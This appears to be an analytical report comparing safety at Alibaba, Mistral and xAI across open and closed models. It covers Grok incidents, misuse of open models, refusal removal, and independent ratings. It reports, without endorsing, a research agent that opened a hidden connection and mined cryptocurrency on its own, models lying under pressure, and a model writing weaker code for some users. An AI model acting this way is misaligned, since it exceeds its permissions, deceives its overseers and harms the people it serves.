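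According to Booz Allen Hamilton's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for US government users. Qwen3-Coder wrote about 130% more. This figure can't be compared directly with Hirundo's much smaller gap. The two studies must have measured different things, because a failure rate that starts at 59% cannot more than double. Both found a difference in the same direction, which makes it less likely that Hirundo's result is a fluke of one task.

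Booz Allen has interests of its own, since it works for the US government and recommended blocking untrusted models from government systems. The design also can't separate a model's origin from its openness, because all four Chinese models have open weights and the one American model is closed. Adding an open American model, such as gpt-oss, or a closed Qwen model would have helped.

### How well trained behaviour survives modification

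Interpretic's and Hirundo's results also give evidence of how much of a developer's training survives when other people can change the weights, which matters only for open models. In both cases, most of the targeted behaviour disappeared. Interpretic reported that the number of censored answers fell from 98 to 4. Hirundo reported that on its own set of 500 questions about China, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. The modified model did about as well as the original on ten other programming tasks, so Hirundo seems to have removed the behaviour without much damage to the model's other abilities.

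Neither company tested whether refusals about weapons or crime are as easy to remove as political ones. There is no obvious reason why political refusals should be much weaker than the other refusals Alibaba trained into the same weights, though they may be a special case.

Removal was incomplete in one comparison, where Hirundo's modified model still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo thinks the effect had shifted from the client's country to the type of organisation.

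Outsiders can use the same freedom to repair a model. If Hirundo's measurements are right, it fixed a security fault that Alibaba had left in a public release. Customers of a closed Qwen model would have to wait for Alibaba to fix such a fault. But Hugging Face lists more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them still refuse the requests the originals refused.

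### Model size and the few tests of closed models

Results from the security company F5 (2026) show how much model size can distort a comparison of open and closed models. F5 scored eight open Qwen3.5 models of different sizes on its CASI index, where a higher score means better resistance to attack. The two smallest, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, scored below 2, while the largest, with 397 billion, scored 92.37. Openness can't explain that difference, since all eight models were open.

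The few outside results on closed models mostly concern things other than how the models handle harmful requests. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Qwen3.7-Max had the lowest hallucination rate of the leading models it tested, at 23%. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* attributes this partly to the model declining to respond to more than half of the prompts. Declining that often would also raise its score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so Qwen3.7-Max would look safe even if it frustrated users by declining harmless requests too.

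A study of the 2026 US midterms found that Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of forced choices, while OpenAI's GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's objection that a test through the API does not reflect ChatGPT. The same could be true of Grok, whose behaviour depends heavily on xAI's hidden instructions. Microsoft's unfavourable safety results for Grok 4 are more relevant here, but they cover only a closed model.

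### Comparisons that are still missing

The table lists comparisons that would say more about how the companies divide their safety work. None appears to have been published.

| Company | Open version | Closed version | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max download | Qwen3.8-Max service | What Alibaba's hosting adds |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max download | Qwen4-Max | Whether the closed successor refuses more |
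| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Flash | Whether the upload habit reached paying customers |
| Mistral | Large 4 download | Large 4 service | What Mistral's moderation adds |
| xAI | Grok 2 download | Grok 4.6 or 4.7 | How far behind the released model's safety is |

CAISI already has much of what the first and fourth comparisons require. In its assessment of Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, CAISI tested whether the model would help develop cyberattacks and answer sensitive biological questions, and how well it resisted hijacking and jailbreaks. It could run the same tests on Qwen3.8-Max and Large 4, then repeat them through the companies' APIs. The API tests are harder to run because a company may close the account of anyone who sends it thousands of harmful requests.

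The best test for Grok 2 would compare the released weights with the service X users had in 2024, including the instructions and filters xAI used then. That comparison may no longer be possible because xAI has since replaced the service several times.

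## Incidents in use, and why they are easier to see in closed services

The best-documented public failures at the three companies happened in xAI's hosted products. Grok published antisemitic posts in July 2025 and millions of sexualised images around the start of 2026. In July 2026 a researcher found that xAI's coding tool was copying users' files to the company's servers. People can misuse a downloaded model without its developer finding out, so these incidents are weak evidence that closed models are more dangerous than open ones.

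| Incident | Scale | Main cause | xAI's fix | Could the fix reach downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours | Instructions, perhaps also the model | New instructions, a filter on posts | No |
| Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026 | 1.8 to 3 million images (estimates) | Product design, missing filters | Limits on editing photos of real people | No |
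| Grok Build uploads, July 2026 | Number of users undisclosed | The tool's design | Uploads switched off, code published | Not needed, since the model was not at fault |

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok's account on X replies publicly when users tag it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend of 2025, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

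xAI blamed a different change. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company explains that an update on the night of 7 July accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records. xAI said the instructions made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, and that the fault was independent of the language model.

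Musk disagreed, at least in part. According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations may be partly right. The timing suggests that the instructions set off the posts, but a model trained on cleaner text might only have been rude when given the same instructions. xAI could have checked by running the model with and without the instructions, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

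xAI first deleted posts and began filtering hate speech from Grok's replies before they were posted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It also paused the replies, removed the old code and published the new system prompt. Turkey banned the chatbot for insulting its president. In September the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts, IT-Online reports.

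Whether Musk was right matters because xAI has promised to open Grok 3, which was presumably the model behind the posts, since Grok 4 was not yet out. People who downloaded Grok 3 would not get the bad instructions, which were in the code that connects Grok to X. They would still get any fault in the weights, and they wouldn't get the new filter. Musk's remedy, cleaner training data for a later model, would not change Grok 3.

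### Sexualised images of real people

xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. People could reply to a stranger's photo on X and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the result in public.

The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, included men and children and estimated three million in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures behind that estimate. CCDH sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised:

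12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging the images would widen it. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photos of real people and pictures of people who don't exist.

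The main causes were the product's design and missing filters. The image model had to be able to make such pictures, but xAI chose to let people edit strangers' photos and to publish the results. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". xAI blames "bad actors" and says it tightened its protections promptly.

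xAI also had very few people working on the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. xAI's published tests favour its closed models, but this was still a tiny team for a service of that size.

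On 9 January xAI limited image editing to paying users. Five days later it stopped Grok's X account from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing. According to DW, it also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Later that month an official told reporters that these measures did not satisfy the Commission. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

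Most of the official cases remain open:

- **Britain:** The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it had made no finding by mid-October, when it narrowed the case to illegal content. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.
- **European Union:** The Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December. Vergnolle notes that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them.
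- **United States:** Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon followed in November. New Mexico sued on 1 December, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children living in the state, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

xAI does not appear to have released Grok's image generator, so there should be no downloaded copies to repair. If it had, these fixes would not have reached them. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* lists four demands from a coalition of more than 25 attorneys general. They wanted to know how xAI would stop Grok from making such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content. xAI could do very little of this for a model running on someone else's computer.

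### The Grok Build uploads

A researcher who publishes as cereblab reported on 12 July 2026 that Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding tool, was uploading entire projects to the company's cloud storage. The uploads included old versions of files, which can contain passwords the developer has since deleted. xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

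In one test, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.1 gigabytes to storage, nearly 28,000 times as much. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that cereblab also recovered a file from another upload that the agent had been told not to open. In cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex uploaded no such bundle. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) quotes a user who ran Grok Build in a home directory and saw it upload login keys, a password database and "my documents, photos, videos, everything".

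The fault was in the tool, which sent the files through a separate channel from the one it used for the model, so a safer model would have made no difference. Someone who ran downloaded weights with another coding tool would not have been exposed.

On 13 July the same version of the program stopped uploading. xAI had evidently changed a setting on its servers and could change it back, as CyberInsider notes. Musk promised to delete the uploaded data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) warned that developers might still need to replace their passwords and keys, because deletion could not undo any exposure. xAI has not disclosed how many people were affected.

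xAI then published the tool's code, in which Willison found parts of the upload feature still present but apparently disabled. This is the one Grok incident that led to a more open product, although xAI opened the code and not a model.

A later problem seems to have been minor. In August 2026, Grok gave some users nonsensical answers, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch.

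### Misuse of open Qwen and Mistral models

Criminals and spies have used open models from Alibaba and Mistral too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed malware called LameHug to government officials. The malware used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write commands that collected information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

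Investigators could identify the model because LameHug called it through Hugging Face's API instead of running it on the victim's computer, and the malware contained the model's name. Hugging Face could also cut off the attackers' access. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server and copied its commands into ordinary malware, CERT-UA probably could not have told that a language model was involved.

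In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two chatbots offered to criminals under the name WormGPT. One used Grok through xAI's API, and the other used Mixtral, an open Mistral model. Cato identified the models by getting the bots to reveal their hidden instructions. The two services were much the same, but xAI could close the account of the seller using Grok, while Mistral could do nothing if the other seller ran Mixtral on rented hardware.

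These cases show that misuse happens, but not how common it is. Both were discovered because the attackers or sellers left a model where investigators could question it or see its name. A careful user of a downloaded model would prevent investigators from doing either.

Concerns about Grok's released weights mostly involve potential harm. When xAI released Grok 2's weights, Outlook Business reported worries about misuse and pointed to Grok's recent hateful posts, but gave no example of anyone misusing the downloaded model.

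### Why hosted failures are easier to see

A developer that hosts its model has accounts, logs and a complaints address. On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok (Maruf, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). If he had used a downloaded model, xAI would have had no record of what he did. The police might have found the images on his computer, but they might not have known which model made them.

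This can badly distort incident counts. Suppose hosted models and downloaded models each cause 100 serious harms in a year. If outsiders trace 30 harms to hosted models but only 2 to downloaded ones, hosted models will look 15 times as dangerous in the public record.

Part of the difference is real, though. Grok has tens of millions of users, far more than Grok 2 has downloads. One download can serve many people, but probably not enough to close that gap. A hosted product can also have faults that a file of weights can't, such as Grok Build's uploads.

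Grok is also easier to monitor than other hosted chatbots because it answers publicly on X. The New York Times and CCDH could count its images only because Grok posted them there. People use Alibaba's Qwen Studio and Mistral's Vibe mostly in private, so researchers have no similar stream of answers to sample. If one of those services had produced harmful images at the same rate, outsiders would have had to rely on leaks, complaints or company disclosures to find out. The long list of Grok incidents is therefore weak evidence that Alibaba and Mistral run safer services.

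### Whether incidents draw repairs to closed products

xAI changed its hosted service after all three incidents, which fits the first half of the claim that public pressure makes companies repair their closed products and neglect their open ones. In a lawsuit, former engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kim's complaint also describes how he was working on a new assessment of Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the Hitler posts. xAI's safety team was so small that even one person's time was a large share of the total.

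Regulation also makes incidents easier to see in closed services. Ofcom is investigating X under duties that apply to services where users share content, and it has no obvious way to use those duties to order changes to a model on someone's own computer.

There is less evidence for the second half of the claim. xAI released Grok 2 about six weeks after the antisemitic posts and put no warning about extremist answers on the download page. But Grok 2 was probably not the model behind the posts, so this is not a clear case of xAI leaving a known fault in an open model. The image editing and file uploads were also features of hosted products, so xAI had to fix them there.

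Mistral comes closest to a counterexample. It said it would tighten Large 4's safeguards after observing that the model could make attacks easier. If it publishes new weights, it will have improved an open model in response to a known risk. But Mistral observed this risk after it began hosting a preview of the model, where it could see what users were doing.

A fairer test would compare the same fault in an open model and a closed one. Cohere reported that an open Qwen model tried to upload a file, which may allow that comparison if Alibaba's hosted version does the same. In this case, the open model would be easier to watch because Hugging Face keeps a public history of changes to a model's files. Anyone can see there whether Alibaba replaces the weights or adds a warning, whereas Alibaba could repair the hosted version without telling anyone.

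## How independent ratings score the three companies

None of the main independent ratings gives a company separate scores for its open and closed models. Two of the ratings cover all three companies, and both score all three below average, with Alibaba the highest. The ratings depend heavily on what companies publish.

| Rating | Subject | Alibaba | Mistral | xAI | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
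| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosure, out of 100 | 26 | 18 | 14 | 14 to 95 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety practices, out of 4.3 | 0.87 (D-) | 0.33 (F) | 0.65 (F) | 0.33 to 2.66 |

The two ratings rank Mistral and xAI differently, partly because the raters looked at different models. xAI shares last place for disclosure, while Mistral is last for safety practices.

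### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a list of 100 items, with one point for each item a company disclosed. Most of the items were about one flagship model per company. Scoring finished before October 2025, and no newer edition seems to have appeared.

IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's three editions. The average fell about 17 points from the previous year, to 41 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* and 40 according to Stanford University (2025), a difference probably due to rounding. The team had made several items harder to satisfy, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

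The three totals are hard to compare because the team rated a mix of open and closed models. Qwen3 is an open family, while Mistral Medium 3 and Grok 3 are closed. Alibaba's 8-point lead over Mistral is therefore a gap between one company's open models and another's closed model.

Stanford CRFM scored Alibaba mainly on the Qwen3 technical report, which describes the open models. Alibaba got three points on the first 16 items, which all concern training data. Two were for naming the models that generated synthetic training data and explaining what that data was for. The third was for disclosing the total amount of training data, 36 trillion tokens. If Stanford CRFM had judged Qwen3-Max by its launch post, Alibaba would probably have kept only the point for the amount of data. Alibaba's total score is therefore weak evidence of how open the company is about Qwen-Max.

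The report on Alibaba also looks beyond downloadable models. For the items on user data, it uses the privacy policy of the hosted Qwen Chat, in which Alibaba reserves the right to improve its models with "de-identified user content". Alibaba got no points for this because it didn't disclose whether other products also supply data.

Mistral got no points on the first 26 items, which cover data, computing and energy. An open model would have scored the same on most of them. Stanford CRFM quotes a Mistral help page that reads "We do not communicate on our training datasets", and this policy also covers the open models. The hardware item is an exception, because Mistral disclosed nothing about the processors used for Medium 3, but its model card for the open Large 3 gives the number used for that model. Large 3 came out too late to be scored.

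The team rated xAI on Grok 3 rather than Grok 2, whose weights xAI had just released, or Grok 4, which had a safety report. Choosing a different model could have raised or lowered xAI's total.

### The European Open Source AI Index

Researchers supported by the Centre for Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council run this index. They check whether a developer has released a model's data, weights and training code, how well it has documented them, and what the licence allows. None of the categories covers refusals or dangerous capabilities, so a model that helps users build weapons could still score well.

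The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) records open weights for both the base and tuned models, under Apache 2.0. The index's entry for xAI's Grok 2 records open weights only for the tuned model, under a licence that the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise. Neither company released training data, training code or a paper. By this measure Mistral is more open than xAI, but both give outsiders little to study apart from the weights.

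The Large 3 entry mistakenly links to the model card for MiniMax-M2.5, a different company's model. It also lists no hardware, although Mistral's own card mentions 3,000 processors. The researchers may have read the wrong card, or read the right one and pasted the wrong link.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The grades covered six domains with 37 indicators, and the experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Alibaba scored 0.22 points higher than xAI, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed on that gap.

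| Domain | Alibaba | Mistral | xAI | Range across nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | D- | F to C+ |
| Current harms | C- | F | F | F to B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | D | F to B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F to D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | F to B |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D | D- to B+ |

This was Mistral's first appearance. The previous edition covered eight companies, but not Mistral, according to *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

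Only the first two domains focus on particular models. For Alibaba, the institute used Qwen 3.5 Max in one domain and a preview of Qwen3.6-Max for most of the tests in the other. For xAI, it used versions of Grok from 4.1 to 4.3, and for Mistral it used Large 3 throughout. The index therefore mostly compares closed models from Alibaba and xAI with an open one from Mistral, which is almost the reverse of Stanford's selection.

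#### Risk assessment, mitigations and outside testing

On risk assessment, the institute found no published dangerous-capability tests for the Qwen or Mistral models. xAI had reported tests on biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, but nothing on whether Grok could automate AI research. One expert said xAI's assessment had "gaping holes".

Alibaba, Mistral and xAI had not described any outside safety testing before release, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had. None of the nine companies had independent experts check the quality of its own safety tests. xAI runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders up to $20,000 for finding security flaws, but the rules exclude unsafe behaviour by the model. The institute found no public bug bounty at Alibaba or Mistral.

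The index recorded no safeguards against tampering in any of the three companies' released weights. Open weights can count for or against a company. One indicator treats their release as a risk, while another, on privacy, considers whether customers can run a powerful model on their own machines.

Openness alone does not explain Mistral's F for current harms, because Z.ai also publishes its flagship model's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards and got a C-.

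#### The benchmark scores

The current-harms domain also includes results from public safety benchmarks, which are among the few outside tests of how a closed Qwen model handles harmful requests. The ranges cover eight companies because Meta's model had no results.

| Test | Qwen3.6-Max preview (closed) | Grok 4.3 (closed) | Mistral Large 3 (open) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher is safer** | | | | |
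| HELM Safety | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| TrustLLM | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| **Lower is safer** | | | | |
| Hazardous virology questions not refused | 99.5% | 43.9% | 100% | 42.3% to 100% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 38.5% | 48.3% | 58.6% | 9.9% to 58.6% |

The institute calls the virology figure a refusal rate but averages it with scores where lower is better, so the figure is presumably the share of questions the model did not refuse.

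The closed Qwen model had the best HELM Safety score of the eight, yet it refused almost none of the expert-level virology questions. HELM Safety mostly covers more familiar harms, such as violence, fraud and harassment. Alibaba seems to have trained or filtered its hosted model well for those harms but hardly at all for specialised biology. Keeping the weights closed had not led Alibaba to restrict this knowledge. The training against biological and chemical risks that it announced for Qwen4-Max in November may have changed that.

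Grok refused more than half of the virology questions, which fits xAI's use of filters for restricted biology. Hosted filters may have affected the scores for both Qwen and Grok.

Mistral's low HELM Safety score is partly due to one odd result. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Large 3 scored 0.14. The questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. The graders required an exact match, and the model may simply have given its answers in the wrong format. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on the same test, and its average of 0.87 works out only if the testers left that result out. With the same treatment, Mistral would score:

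(0.47 + 0.91 + 0.90 + 0.94) / 4 ≈ 0.81

That would put it level with Z.ai and DeepSeek. But Mistral would still have the worst score for resisting jailbreaks (0.47), and its AIR-Bench score is barely half that of the next-lowest model. AIR-Bench uses 5,694 prompts based on regulations and company policies, so a few formatting errors are unlikely to explain that result.

#### Mistakes and missing events

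The institute's evidence has some mistakes. It lists Grok 1 as xAI's open model and omits Grok 2, which had been available for nine months. Its source for Mistral's open weights is a Google search. It also lists survey answers about emergency drills under Alibaba, though it reports that Alibaba didn't return the survey. Those answers may belong to Z.ai, which returned the survey and whose incident response the experts praised. If so, the experts may have given Alibaba credit for another company's preparations.

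Alibaba also received credit for disclosing a failure. During training, a 30-billion-parameter research agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without any instruction to do so. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers described the incident in a paper. The experts' praise for this disclosure helps explain Alibaba's C-, but the disclosure concerns a research project rather than Qwen-Max.

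The grades also predate several relevant events. Since June, Alibaba has released one flagship model openly and kept the next closed, Mistral has published refusal figures for Large 4, and xAI has replaced its risk framework.

### SaferAI's ratings of risk plans

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' plans for managing severe risks. According to Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, SaferAI gave xAI zero out of five in October 2024 because the company had published almost nothing. It rated Mistral "very weak". In 2025, after xAI had published a plan, SaferAI gave it 18%, compared with 35% for Anthropic, the highest scorer.

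Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI assessed 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied its rivals' best practices would have scored only about 50%. Alibaba and Mistral had no framework to assess, so they could not be rated this way.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence in its own safety-frameworks domain but has different graders. Agreement between the two organisations about a company's framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ratings.

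### Whether the ratings reward paperwork

Critics can object that a company may raise its score by writing documents without making any model safer. xAI's SaferAI rating, for example, improved in 2025, the same year Grok praised Hitler and began producing sexualised images of strangers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

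The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. It also says Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with regulators instead. Alibaba could therefore have tested its hosted services thoroughly under Chinese law and still appear to do little safety work if judged by its published frameworks.

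The best reply is that outsiders can check documents. xAI published a limit on how often its models could lie, and critics noticed within days when its coding model exceeded that limit. Alibaba and Mistral have published no such limit, so outsiders can't check their models against one. The objection also applies less to the current-harms domain, which includes test results and incidents. xAI got an F there despite having published more safety tests than Alibaba, which got a C-.

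Stanford University concludes in its announcement that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. A low score is therefore a fair criticism of a company's openness with the public, even if it proves little about the company's engineering.

The objection is stronger for indicators that depend on cooperating with the raters. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company answered its survey, which none of these three did in 2026. Another is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. The institute itself campaigns on AI risk. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

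None of the three appears to have publicly responded to its 2026 grade. Ignoring the survey may be a reasonable way to avoid helping a critic, but it withholds information outsiders can't easily get elsewhere. For example, xAI's answers to the 2025 survey included the size of its technical safety team.
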